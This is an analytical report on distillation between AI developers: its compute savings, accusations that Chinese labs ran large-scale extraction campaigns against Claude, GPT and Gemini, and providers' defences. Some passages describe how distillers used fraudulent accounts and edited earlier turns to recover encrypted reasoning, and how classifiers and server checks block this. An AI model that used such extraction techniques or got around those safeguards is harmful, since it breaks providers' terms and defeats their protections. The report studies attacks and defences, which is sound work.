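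At the frontier, compute mattered far more. The best model in the first period was Llama 2 70B and the best in the last was GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The 5,000-fold figure relies on an outside guess, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's compute. GPT-4.5 also looks unusually inefficient in their analysis, as it would if the guess were too high. When they removed the models with guessed compute, scale was still the main reason for progress at the frontier.

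Their regression on the larger models of major developers suggests that DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta, which fits the comparison between V3 and Llama 3.1. It also suggests that OpenAI is about four times as efficient as DeepSeek, and Anthropic more than twice as efficient. These ratios are rough and could easily be wrong, because they rest on 61 models in total and on guesses about the American companies' compute. But they support Epoch AI's view that a follower cannot count on being more efficient than the leaders.

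Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the whole difference, though he does not rule it out. If he is right, the short lag of the best open models is harder to explain. If training efficiency triples each year and the frontier's compute quadruples, its effective compute grows twelvefold, and a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap in effective compute. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same lag corresponds to a 3.4-fold gap. Even at that faster rate, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of more than seven months.

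The tests may overstate the followers' abilities, or the strongest followers may have more than a tenth of the leaders' training compute. If neither is true, something is reducing the training compute that followers need by a factor of roughly three to four, without doing the same for the leaders. Epoch AI considers distillation the most likely explanation, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

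## Distillation: how it works and how much compute it saves

The developer of a leading model pays for failed experiments as well as the final training run. A follower that trains on the model's outputs pays for the outputs but not for that work, so distillation can narrow a gap between the two that better training methods alone leave unchanged.

Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probability that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, companies that sell access to their models do not reveal enough information for this, so customers can train only on the text that a model writes. People now call both methods distillation.

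### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary training text gives the student one correct token at each position, the one that actually came next. A teacher provides more information. After the words "The soup was too", it might assign 70% to "hot", 20% to "salty" and 10% to "cold", so the student learns about three plausible continuations from one example. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called such probabilities soft targets. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

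L = −τ² Σ p(a) log q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's. If the student assigns 50%, 30% and 20% to the three words and τ = 1, the loss is 0.89. The loss is lowest, at 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

The temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. At τ = 2, the teacher's 70%, 20% and 10% become 52%, 28% and 20%, so the less likely words count for more. Flattening also shrinks the corrections to the weights by a factor of about τ², and multiplying the loss by τ² undoes this. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that language models learn best at τ = 1, with no flattening.

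The teacher has to process all the student's training text, which takes two operations per token for each of the teacher's parameters. Training a student with 7 billion parameters takes 42 billion operations per token, and running a 70-billion-parameter teacher alongside it adds 140 billion. A developer training several students can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them.

In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher rates each token. The student learns much faster this way than through reinforcement learning, which gives only one score for a whole attempt, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains. In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning and used 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking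 Machines, reports a similar saving. Since the method needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's own text, a follower can generally use it only with a teacher whose weights it has.

### Training on written answers

A student that sees only the teacher's text trains on it as it would on any other text. The loss at each position is −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote. In the soup example, the teacher writes "hot" seven times in ten, "salty" twice and "cold" once, so the average loss over many answers is the same 0.89 as before. A single answer is a noisier signal than the full probabilities, so the student needs more answers. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

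The developer starts by collecting prompts. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this is now often the hardest part, and that a dataset usually has around a million prompts. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed questions whose answers were hard to check, along with those that an older model could answer correctly without reasoning.

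The teacher then answers each prompt, often several times. To learn reasoning, the student needs the teacher's chain of thought as well as the final answer. Many companies hide the chain of thought, and Lambert says answers without it would be very hard to train on. That makes hidden reasoning a more serious obstacle than hidden probabilities.

The developer then filters the answers. When DeepSeek built the dataset for R1, it kept only correct solutions and discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. Alibaba also removed answers that repeated themselves, appeared to be guesses, or were too similar to its test questions. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers, usually in a few passes. Generating the answers takes a lot of compute, but the same set can train any number of students, as *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) points out.

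### R1's students

DeepSeek tried this method on six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta. It used the 800,000 examples from the third stage of R1's training, which average 5,355 tokens each and come to 4.3 billion tokens. Three passes over this text with a 32-billion-parameter student take 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND formula. This would take about 2,000 GPU-hours and cost about $4,000 at the speed per chip that DeepSeek reached with V3. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter base model on the same 18 trillion tokens as its 72-billion-parameter one, pretraining took about 1,400 times as much compute as the distillation.

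The table shows the four students based on Qwen2.5 and a Qwen model, the same size as the largest student, that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. MATH is a set of competition problems easier than those in AIME, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
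| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The largest Qwen student came within eight points of R1 on AIME, though it has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters. Even the smallest beat GPT-4o in mathematics, but its score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The two smallest students started from base models specialised in mathematics, so the students differ in more than size. The quality of the base model matters too. A student built on Meta's Llama 70B scored 70.0% on AIME, below the Qwen student with less than half as many parameters.

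The comparison with reinforcement learning is the most informative result. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the same 32-billion-parameter base model for over 10,000 steps with 512 attempts each, so the model learned from more than five million of its own attempts. This model did worse than the distilled student on every test, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on programming. The distilled student had no reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek expected that adding it would improve the student's scores substantially.

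One explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter R1 student could solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts, while models trained by reinforcement learning showed no such gain over their own base models. This fits how GRPO works, since a model trained with it learns nothing from a problem it never solves, whereas a teacher can supply a correct solution.

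*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the student models distilled from R1 were trained on samples of its written output, so anyone who can see a model's complete reasoning could use the same method without access to its weights. Epoch AI instead describes the students as having learned from the teacher's full probabilities.

### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

An earlier wave of distillation produced far worse results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the fine-tuned models did no better than the base models on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, and some scores fell. The models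 had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expertise missed the errors.

Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions.

R1's student models were trained on nearly 30 times as much data as the largest of these experiments used. Most of it was worked solutions with checked answers, which show how to solve a problem as well as what a good answer looks like. Their base models were also far stronger, which probably mattered most. Gudibande and colleagues had concluded that better base models would help more than additional imitation data, and that imitation could replace costly human-written examples once the base model was good enough. The later success of distillation is consistent with both conclusions.

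### Where the saving comes from

The most thorough experiments on distillation cover pretraining with full probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that a formula of this form predicts the student's error to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + m × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's errors in predicting text, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor m reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have learned alone.

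A better teacher lowers the first term but raises m. Beyond a certain point the second effect outweighs the first and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The best teacher for a small model is therefore not necessarily the strongest one. Lambert similarly reports that projects publishing reasoning data have had trouble switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better.

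Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. With enough compute and data, ordinary training always caught up. A developer that also had to train the teacher, and used it for only one student, would have done better to spend all the compute on training the student directly. Distillation therefore saves a follower compute because someone else has already trained the teacher, but it doesn't reduce the total compute once the teacher's training is included.

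These results measure how well fairly small models predict text, so they can't show how much compute a set of reasoning examples like R1's saves. But they do suggest that distillation helps most when compute is scarce, as it is for a follower.

### A several-fold saving, weakly supported

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities. It is hard to be more precise because the estimate depends on the test. Judging by the GPQA scores of models distilled from R1, distillation replaced several times as much pretraining compute as those models used, but their MATH scores suggest it replaced hundreds of times as much or more. Epoch AI therefore looks for cases with results on a wider range of tests.

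One example is Olmo 3, which has published data and methods. It beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's saving in this case. That figure also excludes the compute used to produce the data. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says in Interconnects that the project used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data. DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU-hours for the whole of V3, though on different chips. Much of the compute Olmo 3 appears to have saved in training may have been used to generate data instead.

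The other evidence comes from OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which it distils from its main ones. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters, yet people comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini preferred the full model only about 56% of the time. The mini models do much worse on some tests, however. Having fewer parameters reduces training compute proportionally only if the smaller model trains on the same amount of text, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it does.

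A fourfold saving would reduce a tenfold compute gap to 2.5-fold. If the frontier's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, the follower's lag would fall from eleven months to about four and a half. This is close to the four-month lag of the best open models, but the match is weak evidence because "several-fold" could also mean a twofold saving, which would leave a lag of nearly eight months, or a sixfold saving, which would leave a lag of two and a half months.

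### What four billion tokens cost

The data itself is cheap by the standards of AI development. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the company's leading public model. Generating as much text as DeepSeek used for R1's students would cost:

4,310 million tokens × $40 per million ≈ $172,000

Input tokens cost $8 per million, so prompts of 200 tokens each would add only about $1,300. Discarded answers add more to the cost, and keeping only one answer in four would raise the total to about $690,000. Anthropic charged half price for work submitted in batches to its previous generation of models, and the same discount now would cut the total to about $345,000.

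DeepSeek spent about $10,000 in chip rent to create its examples, because it used its own model. A follower without a good reasoning model could still buy the data for far less than the $5.6 million it would cost to repeat V3's final run. A dataset of 20 billion tokens, the size that Olmo 3 used for fine-tuning, would cost $800,000 before any filtering.

These calculations assume that the buyer gets the full reasoning, which companies try to prevent. Their terms of service have also long prohibited using outputs to build competing models. If a follower gets the data, it has in effect used the leader's chips, since the teacher model generates its answers on them. Lambert argues that this is valuable for Chinese developers who have money but can't buy enough chips.

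### What the student still has to learn itself

Distillation saves the most compute on narrow skills because a developer can cover one skill thoroughly with a modest number of prompts. Teaching a broad range of abilities requires examples from every area, and nobody can list all the areas in advance. Developers may choose prompts with popular tests in mind, so a distilled model's scores on those tests can overstate its general ability.

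Small students lose a lot of their teacher's ability, especially on hard problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scores 10 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH, 28 points lower on GPQA and 44 points lower on AIME. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities. Small models are also worse at recalling facts, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual recall. This is unsurprising, since a few billion tokens of worked solutions contain only a small part of what a large model learned from trillions of tokens.

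To reason well across many kinds of tasks, a student model also needs its own reinforcement learning. This training must use the student's own attempts, so a teacher's answers can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in this stage. Lambert expects distillation to become less important as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He thinks it still helps when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where the follower has no good examples to start from.

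Beren Millidge's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and argues that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. In his view, the teacher's data only gives the student a starting point, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write solutions, as American companies do. He thinks they prefer distillation because it is far cheaper and gives much of the quality. Millidge has relevant experience because he works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation.

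R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples from a teacher, which supports his view for large models. But a 32-billion-parameter model trained the same way performed far worse than the distilled model of the same size. A teacher is therefore mostly a convenience for a developer with a base model as strong as V3, but much more important for a developer with a small model.

Even for large models, a good starting point may save a lot of reinforcement learning. Alibaba first trained its largest Qwen3 model on filtered answers, many of them from an earlier Qwen reasoning model. Reinforcement learning then raised its AIME score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. R1-Zero, starting from 15.6%, needed 10,400 steps to reach 77.9%. The steps are not the same size, and the base models differ, so the ratio of the step counts doesn't measure the saving.

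### Can a student pass its teacher?

A model trained on another model's outputs can outperform it, as happened when DeepSeek trained R1. The model that generated the reasoning examples for the third stage scored 74.0% on AIME. A fresh copy of the V3 base model, trained on those examples and the general ones, scored 78.1%. The student probably did better because DeepSeek removed the teacher's wrong answers from the reasoning examples. This works only on tasks where someone can tell which answers are right. On other tasks, the student is likely to learn the teacher's mistakes too.

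Students can also outperform a teacher on a narrow task. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed a teacher with 8 billion on a type of logic puzzle, of which the teacher solved 64.5%. In Busbridge and colleagues' pretraining experiments, some students predicted text better than their teachers. Lambert suspects that this has happened with leading models too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was for a time better than Anthropic's larger Opus model, and he attributes much of that to distillation from versions of Opus, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

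In a more direct test, described in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia used R1's outputs to fine-tune a large model based on Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning alone brought the model close to R1 but not past it. After large-scale reinforcement learning, it beat R1 on GPQA and set a record for open models. Nvidia applied reinforcement learning at this scale only to its largest model, partly because it had limited compute and partly because smaller models had gained less from reinforcement learning than from distillation. A shortage of chips therefore still constrains a follower that wants to overtake its teacher.

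## The evidence of distillation from American models, and the defences

Nvidia could train on R1's outputs openly because DeepSeek had published the model under a licence that allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell its model, Claude, in China. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of training on these models anyway, on a huge scale. If they are right, some of the progress Chinese developers appear to have made with few chips depended on American models.

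### What Anthropic counted

The most detailed early accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges, between May and July 2026, to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the targets of the Alibaba campaign.

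| Company | Anthropic's announcement | Exchanges | Share of February total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | 79% | Programming by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | – | Reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

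Anthropic says the companies gained access mostly through resellers and networks of false accounts. It identified them from network addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, which in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers. Other American companies had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but many ordinary customers also switch quickly.

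Outsiders can't check these attributions, because the underlying records are private. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls. But OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, according to Lawfare, and Google described one that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

DeepSeek's share of the exchanges is surprisingly small. Even if each of its 150,000 exchanges had produced a usable example as long as those used to train the smaller models distilled from R1, the total would be less than a fifth of that dataset. DeepSeek used some exchanges to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, but R1-Zero alone generated 5.3 million answers during training. Either Anthropic missed most of DeepSeek's activity, or DeepSeek relied mainly on other sources, or Claude contributed little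 to its models.

MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have improved its models significantly. At the same length, they would total 70 billion tokens, more than three times the size of the dataset used to fine-tune Olmo 3. That estimate is probably too high, since an agent may need dozens of short exchanges to finish one programming task. The counts show that these companies badly wanted Claude's outputs, but they don't measure how much the outputs improved their models.

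### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published a much broader accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

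The dates in the part about DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "R1 and V3", but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. At least eight of the twelve models came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025.

The claim makes sense if "R1 and V3" also covers the later updates, which DeepSeek built on the same base. The final version of V3.2 came out in December 2025, late enough to have used data from both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. But the collection must then have continued beyond mid-2025, so the agencies' dates are still wrong. Only the older GPT models on the list could have contributed to the original V3 and R1. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, which R1 matched in mathematics.

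The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. Data from the later models can't have been used in the original V3 run. GPT-4 or GPT-4o data could have been, but buying it would have added little to the cost because model outputs are so cheap.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so a model's presence on the list doesn't prove wrongdoing. A more serious claim is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic may be describing the same case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which says that one distillation campaign involved the company's most advanced models, the Fable or Mythos class.

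### What Chinese researchers wrote themselves

Chinese documents are better evidence that the practice exists, because they don't depend on an accuser's attribution. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an article that AsiaOne published on 17 November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B on 10,750 examples, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers by o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating groups of programming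 agents, then training a smaller model on those plans.

An earlier Reuters review found more than 80 papers and patents in which researchers used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

These documents show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have openly trained models on the outputs of American ones. But the university project's 10,750 examples are a tiny dataset, and GPT-4o was far from the best American model by February 2026. The papers don't describe secret campaigns with millions of exchanges or show what the companies' flagship models were trained on. Reuters also found that government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but don't contain instructions to distil American models.

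### What DeepSeek and the Chinese government say

When Nature reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Gibney reported. They also said they had not deliberately included synthetic data in the final phase of V3's pretraining. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Gibney that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't learned from OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without them.

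DeepSeek's denial is plausible for R1's reasoning, since reinforcement learning alone produced most of R1's mathematical ability. But it covers only OpenAI's models and the original R1, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about Claude or the agencies' claim about later versions.

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's version "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the day after the agencies' advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.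 In July it had said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

Much of this reply defends distillation in general, which the agencies call legitimate. It doesn't address the specific claims about false accounts and broken terms of service. The two governments seem to have been slightly closer in private. Reuters reported that at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

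### Is distillation the core of the strategy?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

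The evidence from DeepSeek supports the second view, at least for its early models. V3's saving over Llama 3.1 came from its design, so distillation can't explain it. The question is open for the models of 2026. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training data and don't always improve the result. Even the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in April that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But Alibaba probably wouldn't have carried out 151 million exchanges if they had been useless.

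Anthropic also concludes that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing. Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers takes so little chip time that hardly any export control could prevent it, though chips matter more for the reinforcement learning that follows and for serving the finished model. Anthropic is more convincing when it says that observers who overlook distillation will give Chinese developers too much credit for efficiency.

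### Detecting distillers

American companies' defences start with detection. Anthropic looks for large volumes of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, and for accounts that act together. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 许 reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began distilling. Anthropic also runs stricter identity checks on some users, including students, security researchers and start-ups.

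Companies have to balance preventing distillation with keeping their products easy to use. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that companies' efforts against misuse have had "mixed success".

Anthropic says that the classifier it uses to stop people extracting Claude's reasoning wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At a rate of 0.1%, if one request in a thousand came from a distiller and the classifier caught them all, about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so legitimate users are also charged when the classifier blocks them by mistake.

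### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers most want the intermediate reasoning. 许 reports that Anthropic measured how much it helps by training student models on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. One trained only on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%.

The second student therefore failed 44% more often. A tenfold cut in compute would have about the same effect, according to the relation between compute and errors that Fogelson and colleagues calculated, although it's unclear how well that relation applies to distilled models. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning in programming and defensive security. But the second student still solved 71.8% of the problems, so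 hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective without stopping it.

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue its work. Distillers had found ways to recover the text by changing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's servers now reject a request if the conversation before the encrypted reasoning has changed, according to the company's *Preserved thinking*. The rule applies to all accounts on its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several other models, it applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning or a linked account can reuse it.

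Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten a long one or change the model's tools. They now have to adapt their software or let the servers discard the affected reasoning, which can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Users of Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything.

OpenAI has taken similar steps, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. Its software drops the reasoning that follows an edited message and checks for leaked reasoning in the instructions a model sends to outside tools. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. These results cover only the attacks that OpenAI's testers tried.

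O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has strayed from its task, and without it a user may notice only after the agent has done damage. Hiding the reasoning therefore does more harm as people give agents longer tasks and check each step less.

### Altering the answers

The American agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the data is less useful for training. A distiller who doesn't notice may waste compute on bad examples, whereas one who is blocked knows to look elsewhere.

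Altering answers is potentially the most harmful defence for honest users. If the system wrongly suspects someone, they would get worse answers without knowing it and could use faulty code or advice. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers. That is difficult because a student model learns from the same correct, well-explained answers that customers pay for. The main results the companies announced that autumn were for protecting reasoning, so the case for altering answers is still largely theoretical.

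### How well the October measures worked

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. These methods combine the restrictions on reasoning with the classifier and stricter limits on accounts that keep trying. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the reduction is in the rate at which distillers extract reasoning tokens.

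Anthropic can only measure distillation that it recognises. If some distillers have learned to look like ordinary customers, the true reduction is smaller than measured. Even a large percentage reduction does not necessarily leave a follower short of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by 99%, 1.5 million would be left, almost twice as many as the examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1, although the exchanges would be much less useful without the full reasoning.

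A better test would be whether Chinese models released in 2027 fall further behind, although the chip restrictions of November 2026 will make the cause hard to identify.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a trillion tokens would cost between $8 million (all input) and $40 million (all output). A company that blocks distillers loses their payments, while part of the benefit goes to its American competitors. Distillers can also switch to a less protected model, in which case Anthropic's defences would do little to slow them.

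### Sharing information and withholding models

Companies can reduce this problem by telling one another what they find. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. A pattern that looks harmless on one service may stand out when several companies compare their records, and the agencies recommend such comparisons. Honest customers lose some privacy if companies share records of their accounts, and one company's mistaken suspicion could lead others to suspect them too. Other companies helped confirm some of Anthropic's attributions, which is the best sign that sharing works.

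The surest defence against distillation is to withhold a model, since nobody can train on outputs they never see. Anthropic's report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 found that almost all cases involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But these had more time to attract misuse than the newer Fable models, and the exception, in which distillers targeted a stronger model, shows that they will do so when they can.

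Withholding a model deprives honest users of its best abilities and the developer of income. Restricting it by country costs the developer less, but Chinese companies gained access to Claude despite Anthropic's ban on sales to China. Governments can also impose such limits. Chen and Li report that the United States used export controls in 2026 to temporarily curb foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, which affected users who had no connection to distillation.

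### The law and American policy

Distillation itself was not illegal as of November 2026, according to Reuters. A company that distils Claude without permission breaches its contract with Anthropic, but the contract is difficult to enforce against a company in China that may have used a reseller. Copyright is a weak basis for a claim over Claude's outputs because American law protects only works with a human author. American officials told their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu that some of the conduct could be intellectual property theft. ClawBeat says some distillers used stolen payment cards or access keys, which is a crime whatever the purpose.

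American policy has so far relied mainly on warnings and help for American developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo on 23 April 2026 accusing actors based mostly in China of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He promised to share information with the developers and help them coordinate, and said the government would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International. Lawfare doubted that this would frighten Chinese laboratories. The September advisory named the accused companies but imposed no penalties on them.

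Penalties could deter companies that depend on American customers or suppliers, though China has threatened to retaliate. But penalties would not undo past distillation. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so whatever those models learned from Claude or GPT is already available to anyone who downloads them.

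## Released open weights as a permanent starting point

Distilling a leading model requires continued access to it, but a follower that starts from published weights needs nothing more from their developer. The capability floor is the level that anyone can reach from weights already released, whatever governments later forbid. A halt could stop the frontier from rising but couldn't lower the floor, which would probably keep rising for some time.

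### Why nobody can withdraw released weights

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) published in 2026, has 753 billion parameters. At 8 bits each they take up about 750 gigabytes, so a complete copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. The model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, shows 410,000 downloads in one month, though some users probably downloaded it many times. It also lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Deleting the page would not affect existing copies, and nobody has a list of who holds them.

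A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. People can then copy and share the weights, run them on private systems that nobody monitors, and get around the model's built-in safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

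A government can still order websites to remove a model and forbid companies to use it. That would stop businesses that obey the law and people who wouldn't bother to look elsewhere, but not another country or anyone who already has a copy.

### What a holder inherits and can add

Anyone who downloads a model gets the result of its entire pretraining. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that pretraining would have cost about $16 million in chip time, assuming the same training speed and rental price as V3's run. The person downloading it also avoids paying for failed experiments and data collection. A legal limit on training compute would have to specify whether the compute used to pretrain a downloaded model counts.

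Adding to a released model costs far less than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning on a few thousand good examples can teach the model a specialised task, and the cheapest methods train a small set of extra weights and leave the originals unchanged. Reinforcement learning takes more compute, but DeepSeek's successful runs to turn V3 into R1 cost only about $294,000.

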